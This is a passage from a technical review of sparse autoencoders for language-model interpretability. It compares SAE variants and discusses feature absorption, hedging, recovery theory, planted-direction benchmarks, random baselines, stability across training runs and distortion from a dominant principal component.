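or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 gets a latent of 0.8, and a concept of strength 0.15 gets none. Removing weak latents is the purpose of the penalty, but reducing the strong ones is an unwanted side effect called shrinkage.

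To reduce the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, gated SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their values. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the *k* largest latents and set the others to zero. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Typical values of *k* are between 32 and 150.

But some activations contain more concepts than others, and TopK gives them all the same number of latents. Suppose *k* is 2 and the encoder produces the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for one token and 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8 for another. TopK keeps 0.9 for the first token but discards 1.0 for the second. BatchTopK pools the tokens in a training batch and keeps the largest values overall, an average of *k* per token. Here it keeps one latent for the first token and three for the second. After training, a single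 threshold replaces this pooling, so that the code for one text doesn't depend on which other texts are in the batch.

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage, and lower values become zero. Training penalises the number of active latents, and because this count has no useful gradient, it uses an approximate gradient near each threshold. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference between this number and a chosen target. They also penalise latents that are active too often, and the aggressive setting of this second penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This presumably makes the dictionary tidier, but a concept that occurs that often must then be split among several latents or left out.

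At equal sparsity, JumpReLU has given the best reconstructions in published comparisons, but it needs the most tuning. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks, so no single variant is best.

### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity can also distort which concepts the latents represent. Suppose the activation for the token "short" is the sum of two orthogonal directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Representing them separately takes two active latents. The SAE can use just one by tilting the direction for "short" to include the "starts with S" direction. That latent then reconstructs the activation exactly, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. However, the "starts with S" latent now fails to activate on "short". This is called feature absorption, and it makes the "starts with S" latent an unreliable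 detector.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split one general latent into several specific ones. For example, a latent for "bank" might become separate latents for investment banks and river banks. Whether this splitting helps depends on how specific a concept the researcher is looking for.

Matryoshka SAEs counteract absorption by training several dictionaries nested inside one another. The first few thousand latents reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them does, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors. A small group doesn't have enough latents to give each word beginning with S its own, so a general latent for such words remains useful on "short", which discourages the SAE from silencing it there. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives absorption as the reason for using a version of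 this loss. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which accompanies a set of public dictionaries for Gemma models, describes making the inner groups narrower than in the original work to study the most frequently active latents.

### L0, FVU and dead latents

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of nonzero latents per activation. The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

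FVU = (average of |**a** − **â**|²) / (average of |**a** − **m**|²)

where **m** is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and always predicting the mean gives an FVU of 1. In the 60-degree example, keeping only PC1 gives an FVU of 0.25, while the true pair of directions gives 0 with barely more than one active coefficient per nonzero activation. Allowing more active latents generally lowers the FVU, so a fair comparison between dictionaries needs the same L0.

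The FVU doesn't show whether the missing part of an activation matters to the network. Researchers therefore also replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts text. In Gemma Scope 2, reconstructions of the residual stream consistently worsened predictions more than reconstructions of attention or MLP outputs did, although the FVU was roughly the same.

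A dead latent never, or almost never, activates. Barez and colleagues report that dead latents can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. They are hard to revive because a latent that is always zero doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error gives no signal for improving it. One remedy is to restart dead latents from activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. Another is to add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error. The Qwen Team (2026) gave such a loss a weight of 1/32 in *Qwen-Scope* and reported that almost all its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead latents after training.

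### The encoder is an approximation

Even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder may not find the best code. Suppose we add some noise to the 60-degree example and try to detect the first concept from the dot product **d**₁ · **a**. If the second concept is absent, the dot product is about 0 without the first concept and 1 with it, so the midpoint is 0.5. If the second concept is present, the two values are about 0.5 and 1.5, and the midpoint is 1. The right cutoff for the first latent therefore depends on whether the second concept is present. Encoder weights at right angles to **d**₂ would allow a single cutoff, but they would reduce the gap between the values with and without the first concept from 1 to 0.87 without reducing the noise.

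*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that each concept is either on or off and that the noise is normally distributed. If a concept's direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to another concept's, no function of a single dot product gives the exact probability that the concept is present. The result covers standard SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, because whether a TopK SAE keeps a latent active depends on all the other latents.

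Iterative inference avoids the restriction by starting from a rough code and revising it repeatedly. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, the evidence for overlapping latents falls. Vafaii and colleagues built an SAE without an encoder on this principle and compared it with other dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. One test was the accuracy of a classifier that could use only a single latent, averaged over 113 tasks. Another measured how well an intervention could change one attribute of something without changing its others. With about 524,000 latents, the results were:

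| Dictionary | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, with new learning rule | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK or Matryoshka, best score | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative, with ordinary learning rule | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

The best method also learns its dictionary differently, with larger updates for directions that are rarely active. The last row suggests that iteration alone isn't enough, although the two iterative methods differ in other ways too. In controlled experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, replacing an SAE's encoder with iterative inference while keeping its dictionary did not close the gap in recovery either. But when Vafaii and colleagues switched off the interactions between overlapping latents on artificial data, recovery of the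 known directions worsened as the overlap grew. Better inference therefore seems to help mainly while the dictionary is being learned. It also requires more computation for every activation.

### Giving a latent a name

Training produces numbered latents without names. The usual way to name one has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the passages where the latent is most active.
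2. Give these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Test the description on new passages. In the version McDougall and colleagues use, a language model sees the description and a shuffled list of passages, and has to predict which ones activate the latent.

They found that rarely active latents score somewhat higher on this test than frequently active ones.

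To find a latent for a particular concept, researchers can compare each latent's average value on texts with and without the concept and choose the one with the largest difference. Ranking latents on a single bad output can also help identify a relevant one. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the Qwen Team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

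But a researcher who has labelled texts could also compute a difference of means directly, and this may work better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen output language. An ordinary difference of means scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, versus 42.3 for a difference of means computed on SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the gap may not be due to the SAE alone.

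A name can be wrong even if it passes a test on new text. Suppose a latent responds to funerals, but the language model names it "sadness" because all the top passages are sad. We then test the name on 50 new passages that activate the latent, all of them sad, and 50 random passages, two of them sad. If we predict that the latent activates on exactly the sad passages, we are right 98 times out of 100. To reveal the mistake, we would need to test more sad passages that have nothing to do with funerals. So Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as well supported only if it also holds up against such difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones.

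A good average score doesn't show that the network learned the named concepts. Heap and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that in several settings SAEs received similar overall scores whether the underlying network was trained or had random weights. The passages that activate a latent most strongly show only what activates it, not how it affects the model's output. An inactive latent doesn't show that its concept is absent, because another latent may have absorbed it.

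### Public dictionaries

Most researchers use dictionaries trained by others, because training a full set takes a lot of computation and storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. According to Liu and Han, training them took 4–16 billion tokens per SAE, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

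Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Each layer has dictionaries for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, each with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four depths in each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters in total.

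Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but only the residual stream. Its TopK SAEs have between 32,000 and 128,000 latents and keep 50 or 100 of them active. For the 27-billion-parameter model, one dictionary per layer adds up to about five million latents, far too many to name by hand. Six of the seven models are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries, trained on a public dataset, for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3. These also cover attention and MLP outputs.

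Google DeepMind recommends that anyone looking for latents related to a particular behaviour start with its residual-stream dictionaries with 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60. The team has made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and offers the new release mainly as a tool for others.

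## When a sparse dictionary finds the true directions

A sparse dictionary can rebuild activations well without containing the directions the network uses. To conclude that it does contain them, we need five premises:

1. Every activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions.
2. Only a few of those directions are active at once.
3. The directions are different enough that no small group of them can imitate another.
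4. The data show the concepts in many combinations and at many strengths.
5. Training gets close to the best-fitting dictionary at the right level of sparsity.

If the first four hold, only one dictionary fits the activations. The fifth is what lets us expect training to find it.

### Why only one dictionary can fit

If the dictionary is known, an activation has at most one code with *k* or fewer active directions, provided that every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If two different codes produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*k* directions that equals zero, with at least one nonzero weight. Linear independence makes this impossible.

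One way to guarantee this is to limit μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Take the direction with the largest weight in the sum. The other 2*k* − 1 directions have to cancel it, but each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. Cancellation is therefore impossible if

μ < 1/(2*k* − 1)

With 20 active directions, every cosine would have to be below 0.026. This is a worst-case bound, and codes are often unique under much weaker conditions.

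It is harder to show that the dictionary itself is unique. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave an early proof in 2006. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, describe a version with these conditions:

- Each activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* out of *M* directions, with non-negative strengths.
- No weighted sum of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out.
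- For every set of *K* directions, some inputs use only that set, and their strengths vary too much to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

The true dictionary is then the only one with *M* directions and at most *K* active at once, ignoring the order of the directions. Peng and colleagues extend this to dictionaries of other sizes. To reproduce every activation exactly, a well-behaved dictionary must sometimes use at least *K* directions at once, and one with fewer than *M* directions in total must sometimes use at least 2*K*.

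The last condition is very hard to meet, because with 100 concepts and five active at once, there are about 75 million sets to cover. Real dictionaries also have fewer latents than the network has concepts, and they reconstruct activations only approximately.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem for this more realistic case, which they call the recovery principle. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which concept *i* is active. For a dictionary with *m* latents, let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the *m* most common. The dictionary recovers concept *i*, both its direction and the inputs on which it is active, if

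*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* *T*(*m*)

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common concepts that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The theorem assumes that the sparsity setting is correct, that any concept sometimes occurs without any other, and that the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

The guarantee covers few concepts. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common concept falls as 1/*i*², the number of concepts guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of the number of latents, *m*. For 131,072 latents, that number is about 362 times an unknown constant. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the concepts than the guarantee covers.

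Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the overlap between the principal components of those collections was usually about 1% and at most 15%.

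These results are evidence against the view that dictionary directions are arbitrary. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and dictionaries can agree because they share the same error. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, so we don't yet know whether the same holds for the residual stream.

### Absorption of a parent concept by its children

The assumption that any concept sometimes occurs without any other fails for "pet" and "dog", if every text about a dog is also about a pet. Let **p**, **d** and **c** be orthogonal unit vectors for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Half of the pet texts have the activation **p** + **d** and half have **p** + **c**. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available:

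- With one latent, the best direction is proportional to 2**p** + **d** + **c**. It has a cosine of 0.82 with **p** and is active on every pet text.
- With two latents, the best directions are **p** + **d** and **p** + **c**, scaled to length 1. They reconstruct every text exactly with one active latent, but neither is active on all pet texts.
- With three latents, the true directions also give an exact reconstruction, but they need two active latents per text. If the sparsity setting allows only one, the SAE has to keep the combined directions.

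With two latents, the general pet latent has split into two specific ones. Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is a partial version of this split. If some texts are about rabbits and the dictionary has no rabbit latent, a pet latent may still activate on those texts but not on texts about dogs, which activate a combined "pet dog" latent instead.

A larger sparsity budget doesn't always prevent absorption. If "pet" has strength *z*ₚ and "dog" has strength *z*_d, then

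*z*ₚ**p** + *z*_d**d** = (*z*ₚ − *z*_d)**p** + *z*_d(**p** + **d**)

If "dog" is never the stronger of the two, the code on the right has no negative strengths. When the strengths are equal, it also has one fewer active latent, so a method that rewards sparsity favors the wrong dictionary.

Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for parent and child concepts. They rule out this rearrangement by assuming that the child can be more strongly active than the parent. However, their assumptions still allow the opposite rearrangement, for any λ ≥ 0:

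*z*ₚ**p** + *z*_d**d** = (*z*ₚ + λ*z*_d)**p** + *z*_d(**d** − λ**p**)

Both latents are active on the right texts, but the dog latent has the direction **d** − λ**p**, whose cosine with **d** is 0.71 at λ = 1. For such families, the theorem guarantees that the latents detect their concepts well, but not that the dictionary recovers the child's direction.

The Gemini dictionaries show the predicted loss and return of a parent concept. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix that activated the latent for "starts with a":

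| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those inputs instead, and their directions included part of the "a" direction. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, so the sparsity setting seems to matter more here than dictionary size.

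### Hedging and the wrong sparsity level

Absorption occurs because it makes the code sparser. A dictionary with too few latents can also mix concepts simply because mixing them reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose concept A occurs in 10% of texts, concept B occurs in half of those texts and nowhere else, and their directions are orthogonal. If there is only one latent for both, and we ignore the SAE's offsets, the error is smallest when the latent's direction is tilted 32 degrees from A towards B. If B still occurred in 5% of texts but independently of A, the tilt would be only 6 degrees.

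Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this "feature hedging" in 2025. It complicates using Matryoshka SAEs to reduce absorption, because we should expect more hedging in their narrow inner groups.

A wrong sparsity level can cause errors even when the dictionary has the right size. Allowing too few active latents makes concepts share a latent, as in the pets example. If too many are allowed, the data may no longer determine the directions. In the 60-degree example from the previous section, nearly all nonzero activations contain a single concept. If the code may use only one latent, only the true directions reconstruct these activations. If it may use two, a pair of directions 90 degrees apart, each tilted 15 degrees outward from a true direction, reconstructs everything just as well. So does any wider pair less than 180 degrees apart.

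This effect can be large. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 128 planted directions, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the directions when it kept 20 latents active, but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

The right sparsity level is hard to determine without planted directions. According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and co-authors found that a wrong level makes the learned directions correlated, and suggested choosing the level at which the directions are closest to orthogonal. Peng and colleagues found something similar. The median cosine between latents for different "a" prefixes was 0.144 in the 32,768-latent dictionary, which kept 64 latents active, and 0.008 in the largest dictionary, which kept 128 active. But a network may represent related concepts along overlapping directions, in which case this criterion would favour the wrong dictionary.

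### When too many concepts are active

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. They analyse a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, with no offsets or sparsity penalty. In their analysis, concepts that share dimensions point in opposite directions or towards the corners of a regular polygon.

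In one of their examples, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the true directions then gives the latents 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept appears weaker than the first, although it is the strongest of the three, and the third appears to be absent.

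But strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no method could recover the original strengths from it. The example violates the premises that few concepts are active and that their directions can't be combined to reproduce one another.

Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error in their model, so the error in the example is in the strengths. Their proof that this solution is unique covers only the limit where at most one concept is active at a time. In less sparse cases, other dictionaries might do equally well, and the theorem doesn't establish which one training finds.

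### Concepts that form curves or surfaces

The premise that activations are sums of fixed directions may not hold for concepts such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats an activation as a sum of points on several curves or surfaces, called manifolds. An ordinary concept direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight line.

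A dictionary can represent a circle of seven days using three directions in the circle's plane, 120 degrees apart, which can reconstruct any point on the circle with at most two active latents. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. The dictionary can also give each day its own latent, which they call shattering. Shattering takes seven latents instead of three but needs only one active at a time, so a strict sparsity setting favours it. Dilution falls between the two, with many latents covering overlapping parts of the shape.

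One experiment trained TopK SAEs on sums of points from 48 curves and surfaces, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, planted in a 128-dimensional space. The SAEs captured these shapes best with about four active latents. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a concept took far more latents than the dimensions it occupied. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account by the same team, gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. "Cold weather" and "extreme heat" are reasonable labels, but neither latent's direction is the direction of temperature.

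Grouping latents can recover more of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues estimated which latents tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active. In a small test with three concepts, this grouped the latents correctly, while using the cosines between their directions did not. When they applied the method without labels, they found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not looked for, uncertainty in scientific measurements.

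Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with fixed directions. A circle, for example, can arise from two orthogonal directions whose strengths are the cosine and sine of an angle. But these strengths always vary together, which violates the premise that the data show concepts in many combinations. We could rotate both directions within the plane and describe the circle equally well. On either account, a dictionary can recover the plane, but the data don't determine particular directions within it.

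### Tests with planted directions

Artificial activations let us check recovery directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. The concepts were independent, and each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity.

In the first version, all concepts were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

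In the second version, the directions' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000. All four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%. Explained variance therefore can't distinguish a dictionary with nearly half of the true directions from one with less than a tenth. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

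TopK's success in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three types must have failed because of how they were trained. An explained variance of 71% is less impressive than it may seem, because the activations contained no noise and the true directions with the true strengths would explain all of the variance.

The percentages give every concept equal weight, however rare it is. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If the SAEs recovered the most common concepts first, the directions TopK missed would hardly ever have been active.

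Korznikov and colleagues expect real networks to be harder still, since real concepts are correlated. But their test is harder than a real network in one respect, because its concepts interfere more with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so with 20 concepts active, a reading along one direction picks up interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45 times a concept's strength. With 160 random directions active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation would be about 0.26 times a concept's strength.

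SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), plants concepts that are correlated with one another. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four types of SAE on it. Recovery here is the highest cosine between each planted direction and any latent, averaged over the planted directions:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 90% | 0.64 |
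| TopK | 100 | 95% | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 80% | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 89% | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 84% | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 89% | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 77% | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 84% | 0.38 |

TopK was again clearly the best. Recovery was better for every type with 100 active latents than with 20, so 20 was probably too few for these data. However, Chen and colleagues found that raising the number from 20 to 50 ruined recovery on their data.

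Rare concepts are hard to learn partly because of the training rule. Vafaii and colleagues show that with ordinary gradient descent, the average correction to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active. So in the second version of the planted test, the rarest concept would be learned about 20,000 times more slowly than the most common. In an idealised analysis, Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, can at best reduce this ratio to its square root, about 140.

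They tested their iterative SAE, whose learning rule corrects for this, on a version of SynthSAEBench with 16,384 planted concepts in 768 dimensions and one latent per concept. It recovered the directions more accurately than the other dictionaries they tested and was also best at detecting the rarest quarter of the concepts. These results suggest that some of the poor recovery comes from how the dictionaries are trained and can be fixed.

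### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual evaluations of SAEs can tell learned directions from random ones. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B while restricting one part of the network:

- Random directions: the dictionary stays fixed at directions drawn at random with the covariance of real activations, and only the encoder learns.
- Nearly random directions: each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
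- Random encoder: the encoder weights stay fixed at random values, while the thresholds and the dictionary learn.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, including the accuracy of classifiers limited to one or five latents (probing) and the score for selective interventions (editing).

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
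|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random directions | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The automatic test of latent descriptions also gave similar scores, 0.88 for nearly random directions and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

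Across layers, models and baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match the trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

Training can also move the nearly random directions a long way towards true ones. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that point. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which limits the other cosine to 0.31, the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the score for editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This stricter test is better evidence for their conclusion that good scores don't establish that an SAE has found the network's directions.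 They present this conclusion as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs in general.

### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two training runs that differ only in their random starting values often return different directions. In dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. When runs disagree like this, either the data don't determine the dictionary or training doesn't reliably find it.

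Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the agreement of individual latents across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Agreement was much higher than in Llama, but the model, the part of the network and the dictionary size all differ. Larger dictionaries contain more rare latents, and in GPT-2 the unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones.

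The unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing them barely changed either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for their lower frequency. Descriptions of 39% of the unstable latents mentioned word fragments, compared with 11% for stable latents. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

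Unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned a similar subspace in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made synthetic data with 100 planted directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the codes for those concepts are not unique, and each run can learn different directions that span the same plane.

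The result is less clear-cut in GPT-2, where the subspace of the unstable latents had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. Knowing that subspace therefore does little to locate any one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable latent. A dominant principal component, for example, can also make runs disagree.

Stability depends strongly on the type of SAE:

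| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.7% |

TopK became less stable as the number of active latents rose, as we would expect if allowing more of them leaves the directions less determined. It is among the least stable types of SAE here, but it recovered by far the most directions in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Agreement between runs is therefore a poor way to choose between types of SAE. All runs can also share an error that lowers the loss, such as absorption.

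Agreement across runs of one type of SAE is still informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but many latents still scored high on the automatic test of their descriptions. So a latent that reappears across runs is more likely to reflect something the network learned than one that only has a convincing description.

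## How a dominant component distorts sparse autoencoders

In most of the ten language models Delisle and Tan studied, the most important latents were less likely than others to reappear in another training run, although we would expect every run to find a direction the network depends on heavily. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layer of each model, starting from different random values. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much worse the model then predicted text. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents had a match in another run (again, a cosine of at least 0.7), compared with only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents.

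This reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Across a whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more reproducible, which fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents matter less to the model. But researchers usually examine the top-ranked latents first. Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, which make PC1 dominate the variance in these layers.

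### Where PC1 dominates

PC1's share of the variance changes greatly with depth. In Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers numbered from 0, it was:

| Point in the network | Variance explained by PC1 |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 5% |
| After layer 0 | 10% |
| After layer 1 | 21% |
| After layer 2 | 59% |
| After layers 3 to 7 | 91–93% |
| After layer 8 | 87% |
| After layer 9 | 78% |
| After layer 10 | 45% |
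| After layer 11 | 64% |
| After the final rescaling | 6% |

In untrained copies of the same model, the share stayed between 4% and 5% throughout, so training creates the dominant component.

Within a single model, the reversal also varies with PC1's share of the variance. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explained 93% of the variance and 8% of the top 50 latents had a match. At the last layer, PC1 explained 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 latents had a match. A researcher could avoid the problem by choosing a late layer, but only if the concept is represented well there.

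### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Let **p** be the unit vector along PC1, and suppose an activation is simply *s***p**, with *s* positive. A single latent pointing along **p** can reconstruct it with the value *s*. Two latents can do so as well, if their directions are

**d**₁ = cos θ **p** + sin θ **q**

**d**₂ = cos θ **p** − sin θ **q**

where **q** is any unit vector at right angles to **p**. When both latents have the value *s*/(2 cos θ), their sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly *s***p**. At θ = 60°, for example, both have the value *s*. Since we can choose θ and **q** freely, there are infinitely many exact solutions. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so it gives the SAE no reason to prefer one solution to another. Each run ends up with a different set of partly aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles.

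Tiles seem important because removing one breaks the cancellation. At 60°, removing one of the two tiles causes a squared error of *s*², three quarters of it along **q**, where the activation had no component. Removing both causes the same squared error. At 80°, removing one causes more than eight times the squared error of removing both.

Real SAEs divide PC1 among many more than two latents. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. To test the explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution orthogonal to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88–100% of the original damage in those three models and Pythia-160M. The ranking therefore mostly measures how the SAE happened to divide up PC1.

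### What an L1 penalty changes

The solutions differ in the sum of their latents, which is *s* for the one aligned latent and *s*/cos θ for the two tiles, or 2*s* at 60°. More generally, the sum can't be smaller than the length of the reconstructed activation, and it equals that length only if every active latent points in the activation's direction. An L1 penalty is proportional to this sum, so it favours the aligned latent.

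SAEs trained with an L1 penalty instead of TopK behaved as this predicts. In all eight models where Delisle and Tan compared SAE types, 95–100% of the L1 SAEs' top 50 latents had a match. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs showed the same reversal as TopK SAEs in the six models where PC1 dominated most. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the match rate of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

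However, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned latents from 65 to about 1,300, over 40% of the dictionary, instead of replacing the tiles with one aligned latent. Of these latents, 72% now had a match. The derivation above assumes an activation that contains only PC1. When an activation also contains a concept, the SAE can probably reduce the penalty by tilting the concept's latent towards PC1, as in the absorption of "starts with S" by "short". If so, the directions that match across runs all contain the same error. The penalty's strength is also hard to set. In a second GPT-2 experiment with the same nominal strength, the penalty switched off nearly every latent.

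### The error that PC1 hides

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. Let *w* be its share of the variance. Because PC1 is at right angles to everything else, the fraction of variance unexplained splits into two parts:

FVU = *w* × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − *w*) × (FVU outside PC1)

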